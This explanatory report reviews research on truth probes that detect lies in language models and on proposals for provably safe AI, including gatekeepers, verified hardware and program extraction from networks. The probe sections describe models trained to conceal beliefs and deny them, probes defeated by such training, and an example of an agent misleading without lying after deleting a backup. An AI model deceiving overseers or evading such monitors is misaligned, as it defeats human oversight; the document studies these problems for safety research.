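Earlier truth probes had failed on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method with a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes correctly classified about 82% of statements about scientific facts, but only 37–41% of similar statements with "not" inserted, which is worse than chance. Adding the original statements without "not" and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

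A toy example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose that one activation measures how strongly the words in a statement are associated and another measures truth:

| Statement | Activations | Score, trained without "not" | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (−3, 1) | −16 | 2 |
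| Paris is not in France | (3, −1) | 16 | −2 |

With only the first two rows, the difference of the means is (6, 2), so the probe relies mainly on association and gets both negated statements wrong. With all four rows, association cancels out and the direction becomes (0, 2), which gets every statement right.

Marks and Tegmark proposed this explanation and found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. They also tested whether their probes were only detecting likely text. In the negated translations, the largest model tended to assign lower probabilities to true statements than to false ones (a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability). Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such data, while the truth probes generally transferred well.

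In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later found a two-dimensional version of the same pattern in several model families, with one direction for truth and another whose meaning reverses when a statement contains "not". A probe that accounted for both directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It also detected lies that a model told in 52 role-played scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression, according to Bürger's summary of the paper. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that the probe may matter less than the model, though the paper counts anything better than chance as successful transfer to negation.

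Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is that researchers can train probes only on statements whose truth they already know. For those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online, so this objection is harder to answer with more data. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't separate truth from these properties using their simple, uncontroversial statements. The difference would matter most if a model had encoded a fact that people didn't know.

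### Making a false statement count as true

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't what the uncle believes, and he doesn't act on them. They suggest that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and the pattern can be mistaken.

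Marks and Tegmark tested for use by adding the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracting it from those of true ones, and asking the model for a verdict. Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}.$$

If $D$ is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises it to 0.4 for the false ones, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. All these tests used Spanish translations:

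| Probe's training data and method | 13 billion: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not"; difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not"; logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, both ways; difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
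| Likely and unlikely text; difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction found from sentences about cities could reverse a model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, which is much better evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe's accuracy is. The last row complicates this, because a direction found from data unrelated to truth also had large effects. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because likely translations are nearly always true, but they list it as an open question. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the pattern can be wrong, because Marks and Tegmark chose facts that the models had very likely learned.

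Keeping track of truth could plausibly help a language model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appeared together, as did false ones. The model memorised facts quickly and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. But a feature learned to improve prediction might track whether a statement fits the surrounding text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth directions depend on context.

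Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore ask for coherence as well as accuracy, so a model that treats a statement as true should treat its negation as false. They leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. In their 2023 paper, they argued that tracking the truth could well help a system predict text, which makes the question one for experiments.

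### Truth probes on newer models

Researchers have since mostly tested whether probes can detect a model saying something it treats as false. Probes trained on simple statements often work poorly on more realistic text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe inadequate for statements written by a language model.

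von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then checked whether probes flagged the characters' false answers. They included a logistic-regression probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words. The scores below, for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, give the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe has the answers backwards.

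| Probe's training data | True answers from normal assistant | True answers placed in the character's mouth | Truth opposed to obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat format, chemical symbols and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from questions like "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The choices were "(13)", the correct answer in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", a wrong answer in square brackets. Probes trained on ordinary statements nearly always scored the wrong answer higher. Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding training examples that instructed the model to answer incorrectly, much as adding "not" fixed the toy probe. The new probe's perfect score is unsurprising, since they designed its training data with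 this problem in mind. The results with characters are better evidence because that data contained no such characters. The researchers expect there are other misleading correlations to find.

On the same Llama model, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Transfer was better in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so chat training may make this kind of lie harder to detect.

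The UK's AI Security Institute tested detectors on a much wider range of models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters and found that lies told on instruction were easier to detect in more capable models. They then trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. One activation probe's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and another's from 0.81 to 0.65, with lies and honest answers weighted equally so that guessing scores 0.5. A separate language model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where that reasoning revealed the belief. They also corrected a calibration error in a widely cited 2025 deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The correction cut the probe's detection rate from at least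 96% to 73.2% at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes might still be useful alongside other auditing tools, but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes. Such probes may therefore still serve the MIT group's modest aim of diagnosis, but they are very unlikely to provide a guarantee.

A model may still contain information that a probe fails to find. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models instructed to answer falsely and a model that had learned to do so through rewards for false answers. At the final layer, probes trained only on obedient, honest contexts scored near zero, which means they had the answers backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on the model trained by rewards. However, researchers need examples of the deception they want to detect in order to build that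 mixture.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. For example, a model that deleted a file and then emptied the backup folder could truthfully report that it had deleted only one file from the main folder.

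## 2023–2024: The provably safe AI proposal and its critics

Even a very accurate truth probe misses some cases, which are enough for a capable adversary to exploit. In September 2023, a month before the two Llama 2 papers, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed an approach to safety that would not depend on detection. People would formally specify what a system must never do, and powerful computers would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance. They called this "the only path to controllable AGI".

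They objected that testing can reveal problems but never show that none remain. They also assumed an adversary at least as clever as the best human hackers, either a hostile AI or a person using one. Making harm unlikely on the tested inputs is not enough against such an adversary.

### Three premises

The proposal starts from the claim that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. Even a superintelligence can't find two even numbers with an odd sum. This is true in mathematics, but a proof is about a formal description, so it constrains a real machine only to the extent that the description is accurate.

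Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on the fact that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length. Even an alphabet of two symbols gives $2^{40}$ strings of length 40, or about 1.1 trillion. Checking one candidate takes a single pass through it. For a toy logic with one rule of inference, this is the entire checker:

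```
for each line of the proof:
    accept it if it is an axiom
    accept it if earlier lines say "A" and "if A then this line"
    otherwise reject the proof
accept the proof if its last line is the claim
```

A practical checker also has to substitute expressions for variables, which adds a little code. Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, has a checker of 300 lines of Python, according to the paper. In a December 2023 talk, Tegmark gave the figure as 350 lines and compared checking a proof to recognising a needle after someone else has searched the haystack. People write the checker, even if an AI writes the program and the proof, and a programmer can read 350 lines in an afternoon. Nobody has to read the proof itself, which may be far too long for any human.

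The remaining premise, still a forecast in 2023, is that AI will soon take over both proving and programming. A Meta system had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems the year before, but people had already proved them, and verifying an entire operating system kernel had taken experts a huge effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to help by splitting proofs into parts, as good programmers do when reasoning about large programs. In the two-symbol example, searching for two proofs of length 20 separately requires checking about 2.1 million strings, compared with 1.1 trillion for one proof of length 40. Tegmark and Omohundro replied to readers who thought full automation would take decades that most researchers had recently said the same about GPT-4's abilities.

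### Code, hardware and contracts

The basic component is proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in a 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running anything. If someone distributed the binary adding program this way, a computer could reject the version with the missing carry. The check adds little overhead because the operating system can record which programs have already passed.

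An attacker could use a computer that doesn't check for proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want provably compliant hardware, meaning equipment that can be proven to meet its specification. One of their examples is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key. Another is a graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that won't run code without a proof.

Provable contracts are rules that secure hardware enforces before it allows an action. In one example, credited to Anthony Aguirre, a processor needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working. A regulator could issue tokens to approved projects, and if the tokens expired quickly, stopping the supply would shut down every AI that depended on them. Laboratories use a similar safeguard for some dangerous bacteria, which they breed to need a rare chemical. Other contracts would govern changes to existing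 ones, for instance by requiring a vote.

All this equipment is supposed to work together. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under the proposal, the design program, the processors it runs on, the laboratory's DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the group would have to defeat all of them.

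Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the AI people finally deploy would generally not be a neural network, a part of the plan they describe as controversial. Networks are good at learning because calculus shows how to improve every weight, but this advantage applies only during training. An AI would therefore either write ordinary code directly or study a trained network and translate what it had learned into code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, but their evidence is thin, mainly that older methods beat networks at simple tasks such as filling in values between known data points.

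### Does "the only path" follow?

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. The theorem says that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in everything those axioms could describe. Because computers have finitely many states, they reason, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find a way to do so.

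The claim that an unprovable safety property can be violated is true for a single, fully described machine with finitely many states. Showing this hardly requires Gödel's work, because checking every state would prove any safety property that holds. But that proof may be much too long to write down, so a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it.

A violation can also exist without anyone being able to carry it out. If a computer opens for a secret key of 128 random bits, nobody can prove that intruders will never get in, because a lucky guess would work. But there are 2^128 possible keys, far too many to try. Cryptographers instead prove that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of success, usually by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Tegmark and Omohundro sensibly recommend this style of proof for hardware, but it doesn't establish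 the absolute impossibility on which their argument depends.

Their claim also gets stronger as the paper goes on. At the start, they say proof is the only path that *guarantees* safe AGI, which is nearly true by definition. Later, they say it is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. The later claim requires every unproved system to fail eventually, and their evidence is narrower than that. They cite a result that if training makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it, the model isn't protected from someone searching for the right prompt. They also point out that anyone can modify an openly available model. These are good reasons not to rely on such training, but they don't show that proofs will be available to replace it.

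Some people who fear AI at least as much as Tegmark does reject his proposal. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It says that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, since we might be wrong about how the world works. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had made a similar objection, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

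### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro presented a broader and more careful version of the proposal with 15 co-authors in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats the 2023 proposal as one of a family of approaches with three components. A world model mathematically describes the effects of an AI's output. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

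For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. The specification would be a rulebook, and the verifier might establish that a planned manoeuvre has less than a certain chance of causing a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
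|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a guaranteed limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

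"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) ranks verification methods by the strength of the guarantees they provide. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 to 3. The paper mentions that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release and that users found ways around its safety measures within a day. For strong guarantees, the paper requires at least level 8, where a search that stops after a finite time comes with a measure of how much it has left uncovered. A formal proof that failure is impossible within the world model can count as level 9.

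The framework weakens the original proposal by accepting probabilities where the 2023 paper spoke of impossibility. It also makes the guarantee explicitly depend on a model that may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of the resulting discount. If a plan provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then in reality

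$$P(\text{specification holds}) \ge (1-\epsilon)^n .$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, the guarantee is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The value of $\epsilon$ has to be estimated from evidence about the world because it can't be proved. Estimates based on past evidence may also be too low, because an AI searching for plans that look safe in the model will tend to find ones that look safe only because the model is wrong.

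Like the 2023 paper, the framework allows for AI systems that nobody can interpret, as long as a verifier approves each output before it takes effect. Supporters call this arrangement a gatekeeper. Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup system that takes control when the two diverge.

Dalrymple and colleagues also say their approach may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees. Researchers might instead extract an understandable program from a network and prove things about that program without a separate world model, which is close to the MIT group's own plan. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt this would usually be easier than building a world model, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They also want methods that take less work, such as testing, to continue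 alongside proof.

### A DNA machine that must never print a dangerous sequence

The proposal's most disputed example is the DNA synthesis machine, which builds a DNA molecule from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. It is disputed partly because the proposal's supporters have described the example in different ways. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines would not operate without "a proof of safety". Dalrymple and colleagues describe machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, but elsewhere they imagine an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some limit.

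In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticized the 2023 version for requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant for a machine to work out which DNA is safe. They had assumed it would only have to stick to a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board, for example. That version is much easier to defend, but the 2023 paper mentions no such list and the 2024 example requires much more than one, so Hatfield-Dodds did not invent the position he criticized.

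A list of forbidden sequences would be easy to evade. A virus with 30,000 letters has 90,000 variants that differ in one letter and about 4 billion that differ in two, and many of them might be just as dangerous. A list of permitted sequences avoids this problem, at the price of stopping researchers from printing anything new until the board approves it. The specification for the machine's control program might be:

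```
for every request r that anyone could send:
    if   the control program starts printing r
    then r is on the approved list
    and  the list carries the board's valid signature
```

An engineer or an AI could write such a program and prove that it meets this specification for every request. The proof would need no biology, because it is only about comparing strings. Keeping the world safe from dangerous DNA takes several further claims:

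| Claim | How anyone could know it |
|---|---|
| The program prints only what is on the signed list | Proof |
| Nobody but the board can sign a list | Proof, assuming that forging signatures is infeasible and the board keeps its key secret |
| The chip runs the program correctly | Proof for the chip's design; inspection and trust for the chip in the machine |
| The chemistry produces the requested letters | Measurement, with an error rate |
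| Nothing on the list is dangerous | Expert judgement |
| Nobody has a machine without these controls | Law and enforcement |

The machine can't strictly follow the rule "never print anything that isn't on the list", because its chemistry makes random errors. If it adds a wrong letter once in 1,000, a strand of 200 letters comes out right with probability $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%, so nearly a fifth of the molecules would not be on the list. An accurate specification would have to allow for these errors and include an explanation of why they are unlikely to matter.

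Experts also have to judge combinations of DNA fragments. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites work in which researchers built an infectious horsepox virus from synthesised fragments. A board that approved 1,000 short fragments would implicitly allow $10^{30}$ different chains of ten. No proof about the control program can cover what a customer does with the fragments afterwards.

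Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might contain a manufacturing defect or a deliberate back door. Tegmark and Omohundro describe one such back door, a hidden capacitor in a chip that a rare instruction gradually charges until it gives the attacker access. The worry is realistic, since Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through hardware weaknesses.

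The proposal would extend proof to the equipment itself. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, making it useless to an intruder. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that the sensors will detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as a problem for future research. They also admit that vandals could easily disable a machine that is designed to disable itself.

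Even so, with the verified program in place, an AI that broke into the laboratory's network could not make the machine print smallpox merely by sending a cleverly malformed request. This is a weaker claim than that the machine is safe, but someone could prove it with current methods.

### Proofs about physics and people

Dickson's main objection is that engineers can prove things about symbols but can only estimate how the physical world will behave. NASA's engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out failures caused by bugs in the software, but it did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk. Self-driving cars have had far more investment, but nobody sells one with a proof that it won't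 crash. Since such proofs would be very valuable, Dickson takes their absence as evidence that they are impractical.

Biological modelling is further behind. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain. Dickson concludes that neither the models nor the data on starting conditions will exist soon enough to predict what a new virus does to a person.

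Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee doesn't require exact prediction. The model can leave many things unspecified, as long as what it does specify is true. For example, if the model correctly specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a safety proof can use that limit without the actual temperature.

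Omohundro has given the example of a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$. Let $x$ be its distance from rest and $v$ its speed. Its acceleration is $-kx/m$, so its total energy never changes:

$$E=\tfrac12 mv^2+\tfrac12 kx^2,\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=mv\left(-\frac{kx}{m}\right)+kxv=0 .$$

The second term of $E$ can't exceed the total, so $|x|\le\sqrt{2E/k}$ at all times. An engineer who knows only that the stiffness is at least 2 newtons per metre and the energy at most 1 joule can conclude that the weight will never move more than a metre from its rest position, without simulating the motion or measuring where it started. Friction only increases the safety margin. The guarantee also assumes that nobody pushes the weight, since a push could move it past the bound.

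This is a good reply to the demand for complete data, and it works well for machines that engineers design to be predictable, but it helps much less with people. A model that lets a person do anything is certainly true, but almost no useful safety property follows from it. One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would write a cautious but informative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another reader called the prospect of useful approximations of this kind "risible". Omohundro has said that his own concern is protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware from AI attacks, which mostly avoids the question of how to model people.

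Ammann also disputes that one must choose between certainty and estimates. A proof can establish that the chance of some failure is at most 1%, and even a short-term guarantee helps if a simpler controller can always take over when it expires. This is a fair correction to Dickson, who wrote as though supporters generally promised failure rates of zero. But it doesn't resolve Dickson's doubt about where the 1% would come from, since such figures for a bridge or a drone come mostly from past experience.

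### Who specifies harm?

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone would still have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on countless facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which truth probes don't yet provide. A measurable substitute for harm might work in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful AI started to optimise for it. Dickson adds that a rule against falsehood would not stop misinformation, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

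Tegmark and Omohundro reply that useful work can begin before anyone has formalised "don't harm humans". It is fairly easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system may be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, for example, even though no one can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

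An example in the 2023 paper shows how a system can meet an easy specification without serving its purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock with that code could be proved to open only when the correct code is entered. In the terms of *Life 3.0*, the lock would pass verification but fail validation.

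### Proofs about neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds considers proofs about the weights of modern networks completely intractable. Even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Treating its numbers as ideal real numbers would make the proof easier but irrelevant to the model that actually runs, because computers round numbers.

The two sides largely agree that neural networks are hard to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to replace networks with ordinary code because networks looked too messy to verify, and the gatekeeper doesn't require proofs about the weights. Hatfield-Dodds objects that explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep deploying networks and someone must deal with the risk. Restricting AI to tools doesn't help much either, in this view, because a user can ask a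 tool which action to take next, carry it out automatically and repeat.

Omohundro responds that a gatekeeper could demand a proof for every action in such a loop. This would work for tasks like routing power through a grid, where people can define exactly what an acceptable answer is. It would be of little use for writing letters or negotiating contracts, which companies also want AI to do. The reader who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work the method could cover, and nobody in the dispute has given an estimate.

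Dickson and the supporters also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that it will get better at proving theorems but thinks the harder work lies in modelling and specification, where experts have already spent millions of hours. In Dickson's view, an AI as capable as a human expert might not change that, and waiting for a superintelligence would be too late. Ammann expects AI to speed up modelling as well, but concedes that people can reasonably disagree about how much and how soon.

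### What the UK's funding programme has changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to have advanced AI do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

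In late 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. His decision reflected confidence in the 2023 premise that AI would automate proving, and later results on AI-written proofs have mostly justified that confidence.

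ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't restrain a model that people can run without one. Ammann (2026), who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

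By mid-2026 the programme had produced tools and mathematical models but announced no deployed AI with a quantitative safety guarantee. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their processes and begun working with companies. A new call, open until July 2026, offered money for verified security components and for teams to attack them. The US HACMS programme, which Tegmark had mentioned in *Life 3.0*, is a good precedent for this work. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

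Cybersecurity is also where the critics had the fewest objections. Dickson recommended continuing to verify code for power plants and water treatment, and Hatfield-Dodds was broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software. In her revised thesis, Ammann accepts some of the difficulties they raised. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and assumptions. Dickson had used the DNA machine to ask how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them, and Ammann also treats this problem as unsolved.

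## 2023–2024: Turning a trained network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal assumed that an AI could study a trained network and rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code. The MIT group soon tried this on very small networks. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues presented MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which trains a network on a simple task and then writes a Python program that does the same job, without anyone inspecting the weights. In the version published in *Entropy* that December, they say they only wanted to show that automatic extraction isn't impossible.

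### From a hidden state to Python

MIPS uses a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries information forward in a few numbers called the hidden state:

$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $h_i$ is the hidden state after the network processes that input, and $y_i$ is the output. The functions $f$ and $g$ are small MLPs that stay the same at every step, like the body of a loop in a program.

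MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task. There are about 75 million possible combinations of width and depth, so it moves up through them in growing jumps until one network gets a whole test batch of 65,536 examples right, then works back down. The resulting size often makes sense given the task. For example, the smallest network that could repeat the number from $k$ steps earlier had $k+1$ hidden numbers, one for each item it had to store.

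Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. Replacing $h$ with $Ah$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the network's output unchanged if the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate. MIPS chooses $A$ to turn many weights into 0 or 1, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. With this step, its program for adding the last five numbers just moved each number along one place and added the five together, instead of containing lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`.

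The hidden state still consists of decimals, so MIPS records it for many inputs and looks for a pattern. Suppose the hidden state is a single number with recorded values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are $1.5k+0.2$ for $k=1,2,4,5$, and a program can store the whole number $k$ instead. If the recorded states form two, four or eight tight clusters, MIPS treats each cluster as a combination of bits. The network then amounts to a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. MIPS fits a formula to each table, using AI Feynman's brute-force search if necessary, and puts the formulas into a Python loop.

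In the binary addition task, the network reads two ten-digit numbers from the lowest digit up, taking one digit from each at every step. The smallest successful network had two hidden numbers, and its recorded states fell into four clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. Four clusters can stand for two bits in 4! = 24 ways. MIPS tries them all and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. Here one bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry:

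| Old carry plus the two new digits | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The output digit is 1 when the total is odd, which Python can express with the exclusive-or operation `^`. The carry is 1 when the total exceeds 1. With its variables renamed and some redundant lines removed, the extracted program is this:

```
carry = 0
for i in range(10):
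    digit = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
    carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
    answer.append(digit)
```

This is school addition again, but the training data contained only sums and their answers, so the network had worked out carrying for itself.

### The proof in Dafny

In his December 2023 talk, two months before the paper appeared, Tegmark showed this example and a proof that the program was correct. The researchers had translated the Python into Dafny by hand and added a specification that, for any two lists of ten bits, the program's answer must match Dafny's built-in addition.

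They also had to supply an invariant, a statement that holds before every pass through the loop. In their invariant, the carry is 1 if the two digits added in the previous pass were both 1, or if exactly one of them was 1 and the output digit was 0. In the second case, the output is 0 because a carry had come in, and adding it to the single 1 produces a new carry. Dafny confirmed that each pass preserves the invariant and that the finished list meets the specification.

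The published proof covers only ten-bit numbers, although Tegmark told his audience that it covered "any numbers whatsoever". There are only 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, and a laptop could test them all in seconds. The proof therefore demonstrates the route from network to verified code, but testing could have given the same assurance about this program. The program also discards the final carry, so it calculates that 1,023 + 1 = 0. It still passes verification because Dafny's ten-bit addition discards that carry too. It would have failed the specification for the adding program at the start of this report, which required the full sum.

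Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, asked how anyone could prove that an extracted function adds correctly without already having an addition function to compare it with. The researchers had one in this case. Mayer expects a specification to be shorter than the program on average, so the objection doesn't rule out the method, but someone still has to write the specification. If nobody can state the rule a network was supposed to learn, MIPS could at best produce code that people can read but can't prove correct.

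### Half of an easy benchmark

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, all of which small recurrent networks had learned perfectly, since they dropped any task where training failed. MIPS produced a correct program for 32. The journal version lists which part of MIPS was responsible for each task, and the results differ sharply between them:

| How MIPS looks for the formula | Tasks | Solved |
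|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formulas for bits | 15 | 10 |
| Brute-force search | 27 | 5 |
| None; outside the method's expected range | 2 | 0 |

Most of the 17 linear tasks that MIPS solved involve recalling a recent number or adding a few recent numbers. MIPS usually failed on tasks that needed the brute-force search, such as finding the largest number so far or detecting perfect squares.

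Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states nearly form a grid, but noise puts a few wrong entries in the table. A person could still guess the rule, but MIPS finds no formula that fits exactly. In other tasks, such as deciding which number has appeared most often, the network stores a continuous quantity and has no separate states to find. The search was also limited to formulas of at most six symbols. MIPS failed at addition in every base from 3 to 7, although carrying works the same way as in base 2. The obvious formula for a base-3 digit, (b + c + d) mod 3, takes seven symbols in the program's notation.

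For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, to write the programs from examples. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS missed. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 missed, and neither solved another 19. The conditions were very unequal. GPT-4 received ten example inputs with their outputs and had three attempts, while each network trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples per step. But GPT-4, unlike MIPS, had learned from a great deal of human code. Michaud and colleagues claim only that the two approaches complement each other, and the results support about that much.

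MIPS's programs can be correct but hard to follow. For a running total, it generated a program that starts at 884, subtracts each number, and outputs 884 minus the result. For the AND of two bits, which takes three words in Python, it generated a program with two state variables and a six-clause condition.

### Programs from transformers

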